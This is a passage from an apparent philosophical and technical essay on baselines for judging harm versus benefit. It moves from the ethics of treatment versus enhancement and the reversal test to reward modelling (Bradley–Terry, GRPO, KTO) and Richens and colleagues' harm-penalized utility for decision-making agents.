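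Others have tried to explain Cohen's examples without his theory. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who ranks outcomes can account for many of the examples by treating historical significance as a source of value. A world that still contains *David* then ranks higher because of the statue's history, though this requires outcomes to include histories. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to psychology. People become attached to things that form part of their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts. To the extent that this pain is the reason to preserve something, an objective that ranks outcomes can account for that reason by including the pain in the ranking.

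### One moral continuum

The philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu think that treatment and enhancement both matter because they make people's lives go better. On their view, the moral importance of an intervention depends on how much it improves a life, and whether the starting point was a disease is irrelevant in itself. Savulescu has gone as far as arguing that parents should select the best children they can, even if society as a whole gains nothing.

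The continuum argument uses the inaction baseline, on which all four people gain 30 points. But those 30 points may not be worth the same to everyone. Raising Ana from 40 to 70 may let her follow conversations, while raising Ben to 100 may only let him hear a distant bird. A defender of the continuum can therefore justify helping Ana first without appealing to normal function.

Malmqvist (2014), in *Reproductive Choice, Enhancement, and the Moral Continuum Argument*, gives three reasons to reject the argument when the choice concerns the genes of future people:

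- It relies on too simple a view of why disease is bad.
- It wrongly assumes that people can pursue enhancement as accurately as they can avoid disease.
- It overlooks the fact that avoiding disease is usually more urgent as a matter of distributive justice.

The objection about disease needs something like a norm baseline, because someone has to say which conditions are diseases. A prior-state baseline could not help in these cases, since a child who does not yet exist has no earlier condition to compare. The objection about accuracy needs no baseline, because someone who accepts the continuum can give enhancement a lower chance of success in the expected-utility calculation. She can also respond to the point about justice by giving people more priority the worse off they would be. Malmqvist admits that none of his reasons establishes a firm distinction between therapy and enhancement, and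 claims only that they make the continuum unattractive.

Some critics go further and reject the distinction because it has no sharp boundary. Patrick Lin, writing in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2009), compares this to denying that heaps of sand exist because removing a single grain never turns a heap into something less. He is right that a distinction can hold without a sharp boundary. But Dan's case is hard because the device clearly does two things: it lifts him above the norm and returns him to his earlier state. Defining "normal" and "earlier" more precisely would not settle the disagreement.

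### Reversing the change

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the present one. Their main example is a safe, affordable treatment that would raise everyone's intelligence. The test works as follows:

1. Someone judges that raising the average level of intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
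2. We ask her whether lowering it would have good consequences.
3. If she says no to that as well, she is committed to the view that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction would make things worse.
4. She then owes an explanation of why the present level happens to be at such a point.

On a graph of how good the consequences are at each level of a trait, the local optima are the peaks, and most points are on a slope. It would therefore be a coincidence if the present level were at a peak, unless something had put it there. Someone who believes it is at a peak but cannot say what might have put it there has reason to suspect bias.

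Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations and reject each in the case of intelligence.

- **Evolution.** Natural selection may well have found the best ratio of heart size to body size. But it settled human intelligence under conditions that no longer hold, when food was scarce and a large head made birth more dangerous, and it favours reproduction over well-being.
- **Transition costs.** The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement because changing to metric would be expensive. Schools would have to adapt to cleverer children too, but they would pay that cost once and the benefits would last.
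- **Risk.** Nobody can foresee all the consequences of greater intelligence. They could be better than expected as well as worse, as our ape-like ancestors would have found had they debated whether to become as clever as modern humans.
- **Person-affecting ethics.** Perhaps we have no duty to create better people. That would not count against enhancing people who already exist, and hardly anyone thinks it harmless for them to become less intelligent by eating lead paint.

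Together, these replies are persuasive, although the reply on risk depends on how likely and how bad the worst outcomes are. The test does not favour every change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, since buildings, clothes and vehicles are made for people of the present height.

In Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test, poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by enough to make up for the damage. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and without further action everyone will become cleverer than before. Almost nobody would add new poison to stop this. Letting the poison disappear has the same result as using the therapy with no poison in the water, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancement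 would have been good in the first place.

The story involves two baselines, the present level of intelligence and the level that would result if nobody intervened. Bostrom and Ord describe these as two ways of thinking about the status quo. Suppose average intelligence starts at 100, the poison takes away 10 points and the therapy adds 10.

| Event | Score if people do nothing | Score if they intervene | To keep the present level | To keep the default | Common judgement |
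|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison arrives | 90 | 100 | intervene | do nothing | intervene |
| Poison disappears | 110 | 100 | intervene | do nothing | do nothing |

Always keeping the present level would mean poisoning the water, and always keeping the default would mean accepting the brain damage. People commonly choose the higher score in each row, so they don't follow either baseline consistently. This is strong evidence that they care about the level of intelligence here, at least when they think only about consequences.

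Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside moral rules that do not depend on consequences, and they allow that giving a therapy may differ morally from letting poison disappear. Their test therefore has little bearing on Shiffrin's objection to harming people without their consent, even when they gain. It also does not answer Daniels's view, since he can agree that a smarter population would be better off and still deny that a health service owes anyone the therapy.

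Cohen's bias is more open to challenge, because it favours the present state as such. Nebel (2015) defends it in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, arguing that status quo bias can be rational. When the Coca-Cola Company replaced its classic drink in 1985, many customers objected, although the new one had done better in blind taste tests. If existing things of value give us reasons to keep them, those customers may have had a good reason that applied only because the old drink existed. Such a reason would meet the demand for an explanation in step 4. This defence works best when a change replaces something. A modest rise in intelligence leaves the same people in existence, so a conservative about value needs to identify what those people would lose.

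### Loss aversion and moral intuition

People tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. This could explain why protecting Cara's hearing seems more urgent than improving Ben's, even though each would gain 30 points. Tamara Horowitz uses a similar explanation in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998) to challenge another moral distinction, between doing harm and allowing it. She explains the intuitions produced by a thought experiment using prospect theory, which holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point.

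The philosopher Warren Quinn imagines two rescues. In the first, we can save either five people from drowning or one person who is drowning elsewhere. In the second, we can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people would save the five in the first case but refuse to drive in the second. Horowitz argues that people think of the lone swimmer as already lost, so leaving him means forgoing a gain, while they think of the trapped person as alive and his death as a loss. If that fully explains the intuition, the intuition is poor evidence for a moral difference between doing and allowing.

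In *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (1998), Frances Kamm asks how far such findings bear on moral theory. Colombo (2018) reports in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* that Kamm has two replies to Horowitz. She argues that the distinction between doing and allowing does not coincide with the one between losses and gains, and that rewording a case changes whether a result looks like a loss but does not similarly change whether an act is doing or allowing. The first reply seems right, because a swimmer whom nobody saves also loses his life. But he would not have kept it without our help, whereas the person on the road would have. That difference depends on the inaction baseline, so even if Kamm is right, her argument does not support the norm or Dan's earlier hearing.

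In *Reflective Moral Equilibrium and Psychological Theory* (1999), Mark van Roojen questions the inference from psychology to ethics. Even if people judge these cases by counting losses, losses may in fact matter more than missed gains. Prospect theory describes the pattern but doesn't establish whether it is a mistake.

A judgement that changed with the wording alone would be the clearest sign of a mistake. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found such a change when they asked people to choose between programmes for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When it was described as one in which 400 people would die for certain, 78% preferred the gamble. Under either wording, all 600 die if nobody acts. The word "saved" compares the programmes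 with that result, which is the inaction baseline, while "die" suggests a comparison with the present, when everyone is alive. The wording seems to change which baseline people use.

Colombo suggests that choosing the certain option may feel like causing 400 deaths under the "die" wording, but like rescuing 200 people and allowing the others to die under the "saved" wording. People would then take a risk to avoid doing harm, and the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm would help to explain the choices that Horowitz's approach attributes to loss aversion. Colombo accepts Kamm's claim that the distinctions differ but thinks that wording can affect both. The experiment fits either account, so it can't show which is right. It does show that people's intuitions are weak evidence for a baseline when rewording the options can make people use a different one.

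### Who gains from each argument

The example of the four people with the hearing device shows that the arguments do little to support one another. The table is based on the assumption that hearing at 40 is a bad condition and hearing at 70 is not.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does society owe the device as a matter of fair opportunity? | yes | no | yes | no |
| May a doctor who cannot ask impose a lesser injury to provide it (Shiffrin)? | yes | no | yes | no |
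| Would it keep something valuable that exists now (Cohen)? | no | no | yes | no |
| How many points does it add compared with inaction? | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Every row supports Cara's case, so it is a poor test of which baseline matters. Ana's case depends on the norm or on a standard of bad conditions. Cohen's view does not support her, because she has never had the hearing that the device would give her.

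Dan's case is the most surprising because none of the arguments supports treating him before Ben, even though many people would call his treatment restoration and might want to treat him first. Quigley's account could support treating him first if he is still attached to the hearing he used to have and its loss distresses him. But the reason would then be his distress, and Ben would have an equal claim if ordinary hearing distressed him just as much. Putting Dan first because of what he once had would require a separate argument that people have a claim to regain what they have lost.

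## Why ranking end states removes the baseline

Suppose someone argues that Dan should regain the hearing he lost, and she wants a program that allocates hearing devices to follow that argument. She could have the program score each result by its distance from the person's earlier hearing instead of by the level of hearing. The program will still allocate the devices exactly as it did before, even though its objective now seems to include the baseline.

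### Why subtracting a baseline changes nothing

Let s be the state that results from an act, U(s) its utility, and r any baseline that the choice of act cannot change. Measured from the baseline, the expected utility of an act is

E[U(s) − U(r)] = E[U(s)] − E[U(r)].

The last term, E[U(r)], is the same for every act, so subtracting it shifts every act's score by the same amount. Ranking acts by E[U(s) − U(r)] therefore gives the same order as ranking them by E[U(s)]. This holds even if the agent is unsure what r is, as long as no act changes the probabilities of r's possible values.

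In the hearing example, the four people's scores add up to 250 whoever gets the one available device. That total is 30 points below the norm for four people (280), 30 below the sum of their earlier scores (coincidentally also 280) and 30 above the sum of their scores without the device (220). The four possible recipients therefore tie under every baseline, as they did with none.

Ranking end states removes the baseline because utility has no natural zero. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical result that if a utility function represents someone's preferences, it still does after we multiply it by any positive number and add any constant. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places but agree on which of two days is warmer.

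The same cancellation occurs in medical statistics. Researchers often measure a treatment's average effect, which is the average outcome with the treatment minus the average without it. Richens and colleagues show that choosing the treatment with the largest average effect is the same as choosing the one with the best average outcome. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80% and an average effect of 30 percentage points. But out of every hundred patients who take the second treatment, ten die who would have lived without it. The second treatment also saves ten more patients than the first who would otherwise have died, so the averages match. The average effect doesn't show the harm, even though it compares treatment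 with no treatment.

The researcher Alex Altair proposed a measure of how strongly a system optimizes, which he calls counterfactual optimization. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a post from the 2024 research programme AI Safety Camp, finds that the baseline cancels out when this measure is used to compare agents. Once the terms that do not depend on the agent are dropped, the comparison depends only on which agent achieves the highest expected value at a chosen time.

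The proof fails if an act can move the baseline, but a movable baseline does not always help. Suppose the program measures each of the four people from the group's current average. Distances above and below an average add up to zero, so every allocation scores zero, including one that gives the device to nobody.

### Giving less weight to points above the baseline

A baseline affects the choice once points above it count differently from points below it. Suppose each point above the baseline is worth half as much:

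v(s, r) = s − r if s is at or below r, and (s − r)/2 if s is above r.

The device's worth to a person equals the value of their score with it minus the value of their score without it. Without the device, Dan scores 70, which is 30 below his earlier 100. Under the prior-state baseline, the device therefore takes him from −30 to 0 and is worth 30. Ben's score without the device equals his earlier score, and the device raises it by 30 points, which is worth 15.

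| Person | Norm baseline | Prior-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Ben | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Cara | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Dan | 15 | 30 | 15 |

The norm column halves every value from the earlier scoring rule, which counted points up to 70 double. It still ranks end states, using a utility function whose slope halves at 70. If the norm varies with age, the program also needs each person's age, which is a fact about the present.

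The prior-state column needs information about people's histories, because Ben and Dan have the same scores both without the device and with it.

This limits the claim that ranking outcomes erases the line between prevention and enhancement. Such a ranking erases any baseline that enters only by subtraction, and any difference in baseline between people whose outcomes look alike. But it can keep a line at a fixed norm if the designer gives the utility function a kink there. Even then, it can't distinguish restoration from prevention, because Ana and Cara both score 30.

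The kink also affects which risks are worth taking. An operation might be equally likely to raise someone's hearing from 70 to 100 or to lower it to 40. If every point counts the same, the operation is neither worth having nor worth avoiding. Under the prior-state baseline, Ben would gain 15 or lose 30, an average loss of 7.5, so he should refuse. Dan would gain or lose 30, so it makes no difference whether he accepts. Both men now score 70 and face the same odds, so the advice differs only because their earlier hearing did.

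### Diminishing marginal utility

Economists commonly assume that each additional unit of a good is worth less to someone who has more of it. That assumption would favour Ana over Ben without any baseline. If the value of hearing is the square root of the score, raising Ana from 40 to 70 is worth about 2.04 and raising Ben from 70 to 100 is worth about 1.63. Perhaps people who think they care about normal function are only noticing that Ana benefits more from the same 30 points.

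The objection holds for Ana and Ben, because a preference for helping Ana first is equally good evidence for a norm baseline and for diminishing marginal utility. But a smooth utility curve gives Ben and Dan the same value, so it cannot explain why anyone would treat recovery from a loss as special.

The square-root scale also gives a health service no reason to stop at 70. The step from 69 to 70 is worth 0.0600 and the step from 70 to 71 is worth 0.0595, a difference of less than 1%. With a kink at 70, the second step is worth half as much as the first. Someone who thinks all health lies on one moral continuum will say that the smooth curve is right and the kink is a mistake, but that is a reason to reject the line between prevention and enhancement rather than an explanation of it.

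The square-root curve and the half-weight rule can also put different people first. Suppose a poorly fitting device would give Ana only 20 points. The curve values this gain at 1.42, less than Ben's 1.63, so it puts Ben first, while the half-weight rule still puts Ana first, by 20 to 15. If she would gain only 10 points, both rules put Ben first. A designer who wants repair to come before enhancement, however large or small the gains, needs a stricter rule than either.

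### Writing history into the outcome

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew the general contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution of goods is just depends on its structure at a given time, while under a historical principle it depends on how the distribution came about. Nozick points out that when some people are in prison for murder, we judge whether this is just by considering what they did, not only how much each person has now.

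On an end-state principle, Ben and Dan have equal claims. A historical principle can distinguish between them, but it need not favour Dan. In Nozick's theory, people are entitled to what they acquired or received fairly, and past injustice should be rectified. If a reckless driver caused Dan's accident, the theory supports restoring what he would have had without the wrong. If the accident was nobody's fault, the theory gives him no such claim merely because he once heard better.

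Someone who ranks outcomes can reply that history is part of the outcome. Philosophers call this move consequentializing. They take a moral rule that seems to depend on more than results, then describe the results in enough detail that a ranking of them reproduces the rule. Expected utility theory permits this because it allows "Dan at 100, recovered from his accident" to be an outcome in its own right. If the move always works, the claim that outcome rankings lose the baseline may be empty, because anyone could put the baseline back by redescribing the outcomes.

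Altair makes a version of this reply in a comment on *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*. He thinks the value of a later state makes the value of earlier states irrelevant. If an agent cares about remembering that something happened, the memory is part of its mind and so part of the final state. Likewise, a complete description of Dan at 100 would include his memories and medical records, which Ben lacks.

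But traces of the past can be altered. Suppose the program takes each person's prior-state baseline from the records. Deleting the record of Dan's old hearing, so that his baseline becomes 70, would raise his value from −30 to 0. The device would achieve the same increase, but deleting the record wouldn't improve Dan's hearing. An objective that covers the actual history doesn't allow this shortcut, although the program still has to learn that history from somewhere.

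The worry about emptiness has a close parallel in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if a policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a designer can make it optimal by giving a reward of +1 whenever the program takes the prescribed action and −1 whenever it takes any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem of expressing a task "rather trivial" if a task is just one desired policy of this kind.

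Such a reward works only because the designer already knows the right action in every state. Consequentializing is equally uninformative if it assigns the highest utility to whatever a moral view has already approved. A more useful question is what information the outcome must contain before anyone knows which act is right. A kink at a fixed norm requires only the present score, a kink at the prior state requires one earlier score, and a kink at the inaction baseline requires a model of what would have happened otherwise. So the claim has content, but it is about what designers leave out of the outcome and does not follow from ranking outcomes alone.

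### What a Markov reward can express

In the most common form of reinforcement learning, designers use a Markov reward, which depends on the current step and not on the history before it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express, allowing it to depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind, it proves that some combination of task and environment has no Markov reward that fits. One example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Suppose the program passes through both states whatever it does. The two acceptable policies are action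 1 followed by action 2 and the reverse, and the two unacceptable ones repeat an action. Together, the acceptable policies use each action once in each state, and so do the unacceptable ones, so both sets have the same total reward. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible reward, both unacceptable ones must earn it too.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no fitting reward. The share with a fitting reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

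Under a Markov reward on hearing scores, Ben and Dan earn the same reward from the day they receive the device, when both move from 70 to 100. Dan's accident may have lowered his total reward earlier, but that reduction is the same whether or not he receives the device, so it doesn't affect the decision.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives exact conditions for representing preferences over histories with a Markov reward. The preferences must satisfy four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about time, which together lead to the formula

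u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Here t is one step, h is everything that happens afterwards, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. An accident can make the whole future count for less, but it cannot change the ranking of possible futures unless the discount is 0, in which case the future stops mattering.

The case of the risky operation violates this condition. Under the prior-state baseline with half weight, Ben should refuse the operation and Dan should be indifferent to it. If Dan's accident leaves the discount above 0, Dan must rank the possible futures as Ben does, so he must refuse too. If the accident sets the discount to 0, Dan is indifferent to the operation, but also to a free and certain cure.

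Skalse and Abate identify other goals that a Markov reward cannot express, and two of them affect the line between repair and enhancement:

- **Strict priority.** A health service might compare policies by how much they restore and use enhancement only to break ties. Except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward orders all policies in this way. If a point of repair counts a thousand times as much as a point of enhancement, a certain enhancement still beats a chance of less than one in a thousand of an equally large repair.
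- **A kink in the total.** A designer can give less weight to hearing above 70 in each separate year. But she may want a person's lifetime total to count for less once it passes some baseline. Skalse and Abate show that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories identically, the total under one is only a rescaled and shifted version of the total under the other. A kink is neither. Their proof assumes that a reward keeps at least half its value with each step of delay, which is nearly always so in practice.

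Skalse and Abate also study what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. For example, an agent might be told to make sure it can always return to its starting state. An ordinary reward can express this task in any one environment, but no ordinary reward expresses it in every environment unless the dependence on possibilities makes no real difference. The designer would have to list all the states from which return is possible, and that list changes with the environment. Skalse and Abate see work on penalizing the side effects of AI agents as naturally modal. A kink at the inaction baseline raises a similar difficulty. Cara's baseline is 40 because her disease would take her there, so a designer who writes 40 into the reward will have the wrong baseline for a patient with a milder disease.

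These results rule out a reward that depends only on the current step, but a designer can still add memory. A common way is to use a reward machine, which *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes as a summary of the part of history that matters for reward. It has a limited number of memory states, and rules for how events change the state and what reward to give. For Dan's case, the machine could be a single switch that flips when someone who scores 100 loses hearing. The reward for reaching 100 would then be 30 if the switch has flipped and 15 otherwise. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) explains that such machines turn a goal that depends on history into an equivalent Markov one, so existing learning methods work unchanged.

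How much memory this takes depends on the baseline. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, notes that when preferences depend on history, the relevant state may be the entire history, which grows with every step. He shows when one can merge two histories that end in the same physical state. The decision maker must be indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future, and must remain so after any shared next step. Under his assumptions, merging all such histories gives the smallest memory that suffices.

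Haskell writes about consumption, but his test also applies to hearing. If the baseline is a fixed norm, the program needs no record of Dan's past. To apply the half-weight rule with his prior state as the baseline, it must store his old score, but not when or how he lost his hearing. On Nozick's view, it would also have to store whether someone wronged him.

### Reward models have no zero

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

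P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. If two answers score 3 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 88% of the time, and it predicts the same if they score −1 and −3. If a score of zero meant that an answer left the user as well off as no answer would, both answers would help her in the first case and harm her in the second. The comparisons fit both sets of scores equally well, so they do not determine which score separates harm from benefit.

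The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility, since the zero is arbitrary for each prompt. A medical answer and a recipe that both score 2 may not be equally good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) applies this to safety filters, which must estimate how likely an answer is to be acceptable, not just whether it beats another. Developers have to add a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot supply the zero this step needs.

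The missing zero does not affect the next stage of training, in which developers adjust the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of it. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work showing that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. As in the cancellation proof, a baseline that depends on the prompt alone adds the same amount to every policy's score, because the model's answer cannot change the prompt.

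Developers can put an inaction baseline into the comparisons by including a refusal among the answers. The data can then determine the difference between an answer's score and the refusal's score, and the sign of that difference shows whether people would rather have the answer or nothing. But if an answer is worse than refusal, the training objective only ranks it lower and doesn't treat it as a special kind of failure.

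Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, explicitly subtracts a baseline. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards. If three answers receive −9, −5 and −1, the average is −5, so the last answer counts as a success even though its reward is negative. Adding 100 to all three rewards would not change the results. Each answer is therefore judged against the model's other answers to the same prompt, all of which may be harmful.

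### The reference point in Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains language models on single answers that people mark as desirable or undesirable, rather than on paired comparisons. The method is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, and it uses a reference point, z₀, to separate gains from losses.

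For each answer, the method calculates r, the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. Its value is then

σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer, and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one,

where β controls how quickly the value levels off and optional weights can make one kind of answer count for more. Training pushes desirable answers above z₀ and undesirable ones below it. The reference point does not simply cancel, because σ is curved: an answer near z₀ has a large effect on training and an answer far from it has little.

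The reference point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average of r over the answers the model in training would give. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, average r over these pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. *SLIME* (2026) describes the reference point in the same terms, and *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO to make models more accurate about facts, also uses the divergence.

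The number z₀ measures how much training has changed the model's probabilities, not how well off anyone is. It doesn't represent a norm for people, a user's earlier condition or what would have happened to her without the answer, so an answer can lie above z₀ and still harm her.

KTO takes its judgement of good and bad from the labels. If people mark an answer as undesirable because it would leave the user worse off than silence, the data contain an inaction baseline. But Ethayarajh and colleagues took most of their labels from existing comparisons, assuming that the preferred answer was desirable and the other undesirable, an assumption they call naive. When both answers are harmful, the less harmful one is labelled "desirable", so the labels lack a baseline just as the comparisons did.

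They also prove that comparisons cannot determine the values that a reference point produces. With z₀ fixed at 0 and β at 1, scores of 3 and 1 have values of 0.95 and 0.73. Lowering both scores by 4 leaves the predicted comparisons and the best policy unchanged, but the values fall to 0.27 and 0.05.

Experiments show that the reference point helps with training. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it, a small language model's score fell from 53.5 to 49.5 on a test of school mathematics and from 52.6 to 49.0 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. In another version, they replaced σ with a straight line, under which a fixed z₀ cancels as in the proof, and the reasoning score fell to 6.1. Most of that drop must come from losing the curve, since removing z₀ alone lowered the score by only 3.6 points. Both tests measure correct answers, so they don't show that the model became better at telling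 harm from benefit.

KTO is also less averse to losses than its name suggests. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, after whom it is named, estimated that the typical person gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, but KTO gives desirable and undesirable answers equal weight by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving desirable answers slightly more weight generally worked best on their tests. They suggest giving undesirable answers more weight where avoiding bad results matters more, as in preventing toxic language.

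More recently, *HUMANLINE* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) argues that the common training methods, including GRPO, all contain a model of human utility like the one in prospect theory, which measures gains and losses from a reference point. According to the paper, the methods differ in the shape of the value function and in the answers they use to construct the reference point. The variants it proposes regularly update the reference model to the previous version of the model in training. This resembles a prior-state baseline whose date keeps moving forward, but the prior state is that of the language model, not the person it serves.

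## Objectives that include the counterfactual

An objective can separate harm from benefit if it compares each person's result with what would have happened to that person under another action. Richens and colleagues turned this comparison into a number that a program can weigh against its other goals, but the number depends on facts that nobody can observe. In 2025 and 2026, statisticians disagreed about whether anyone can estimate it from data and whether people who rely on it can rank their options consistently.

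### Counting harm and benefit separately

To make the counterfactual comparative account of harm exact, someone first has to choose a default action, such as giving no treatment. For each person we then compare the utility of the actual result with the utility of the result the default would have produced:

harm = max{0, U(default result) − U(actual result)}

benefit = max{0, U(actual result) − U(default result)}.

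Nobody can observe the default result, so Richens and colleagues use a causal model to calculate how likely each possible default result is, given what happened, and average over those results, weighted by probability.

Their main example is the pair of treatments described earlier, which both have a survival rate of 80% although only treatment 2 kills anyone. To calculate the harm, they suppose that three hidden traits occur independently of one another:

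- Half of all patients are robust and survive without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, which does nothing for them.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

A patient who takes treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust. She would also have died without treatment, so the expected harm is 0. A patient who takes treatment 2 dies if she is allergic, and half of the allergic patients are robust and would have survived without treatment. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

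| | Survival | Gain over no treatment | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In both rows the gain equals the benefit minus the harm. Richens and colleagues prove as their Theorem 1 that this always holds:

E[U given the action] − E[U given the default] = E[benefit] − E[harm].

For any one person, benefit minus harm equals actual utility minus default utility, because either benefit or harm is zero and the other is the size of the difference. Averaging this equation over people proves the theorem.

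A utility maximizer is indifferent to harm because, by the theorem, an action with K units more expected benefit and K units more expected harm than another has the same expected utility. Treatment 2 has 0.1 more of each. A program that maximizes survival would accept any number of deaths caused by a treatment that saved equally many extra patients.

The figure of 0.1 depends on the traits being independent. If only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If only robust patients were allergic, the expected harm would be 0.2. Survival in a trial would be 80% in all three cases.

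### A penalty for harm

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace utility with harm-penalized utility:

V = U − λ × harm.

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. When λ is zero, the agent maximizes ordinary utility. When it is positive, the agent departs from the default only if it expects at least 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, because it harms nobody. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so it scores lower than treatment 1 whenever λ is positive. At λ = 3, treatment 2 is no better than leaving the disease untreated.

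Ordinary caution about risk does not have the same effect. Richens and colleagues imagine an investor who puts $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so what would have been a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss.

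A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty for variance, and it never makes the clever trade, however risk-averse it is. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because its objective does not distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant takes the investor's original plan as the default and makes the clever trade once the harm penalty λ reaches about 12. Below that, it still multiplies the investment by 20, so a small penalty gives the investor little protection.

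Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to data from randomized trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptoms, and they set the default dose to zero. The average effect is largest at 19.3 mg a day, but with λ at 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose slightly from 19.3 mg halves the expected harm while reducing the average effect by only 0.2%, and accepting a 2% smaller effect removes 90% of the harm.

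These percentages describe very small amounts. With the model's published parameters, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an expected improvement of about 10.4 points, so λ has to be very large before the dose changes much. The harm is also calculated rather than observed in patients, and the calculation assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would be identical at both doses and so cancels out. The experiment shows that a harm penalty can change a decision in a realistic model with little loss of expected benefit, but it is not evidence that doctors should lower the dose.

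### Why Richens and colleagues think the penalty is necessary

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Maximizing harm-penalized utility with λ above zero never leads to a strictly harmful action. But they prove that for any objective that scores only the context, the action and its outcome, there is some environment in which maximizing it can lead to one. A designer therefore can't replace a causal model with a worse score for deaths that usually result from treatment and still rule out strictly harmful actions in every environment. The proof assumes that the default and at least two other actions have overlapping ranges of utility, so that the best choice depends on what the actions lead to.

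The proof uses two environments that have the same outcome statistics and differ only in what would have happened under the actions not taken. Two actions have equal expected utility in both environments, but which one does more harm depends on the environment. An objective that uses only outcomes gives the actions the same scores in both, so whichever action it ranks first is needlessly harmful in one of them.

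The theorem shows that such an environment exists, but not how often an agent would encounter one. The proof also shows a limit of the proposed remedy, which is that a harm-averse agent needs causal knowledge it cannot get from outcomes alone. The two environments have identical statistics, so the agent cannot learn from outcomes which one it is in.

### Awkward cases for the account

In one standard counterexample to the counterfactual account, a woman considers giving a friend her golf clubs but keeps them. He would have been better off with the clubs, so the account, read literally, implies that she harmed him, though most people would say she only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues respond by making "no gift" the default, so that keeping the clubs does no harm. If she were a shop assistant and he had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping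 them would harm him.

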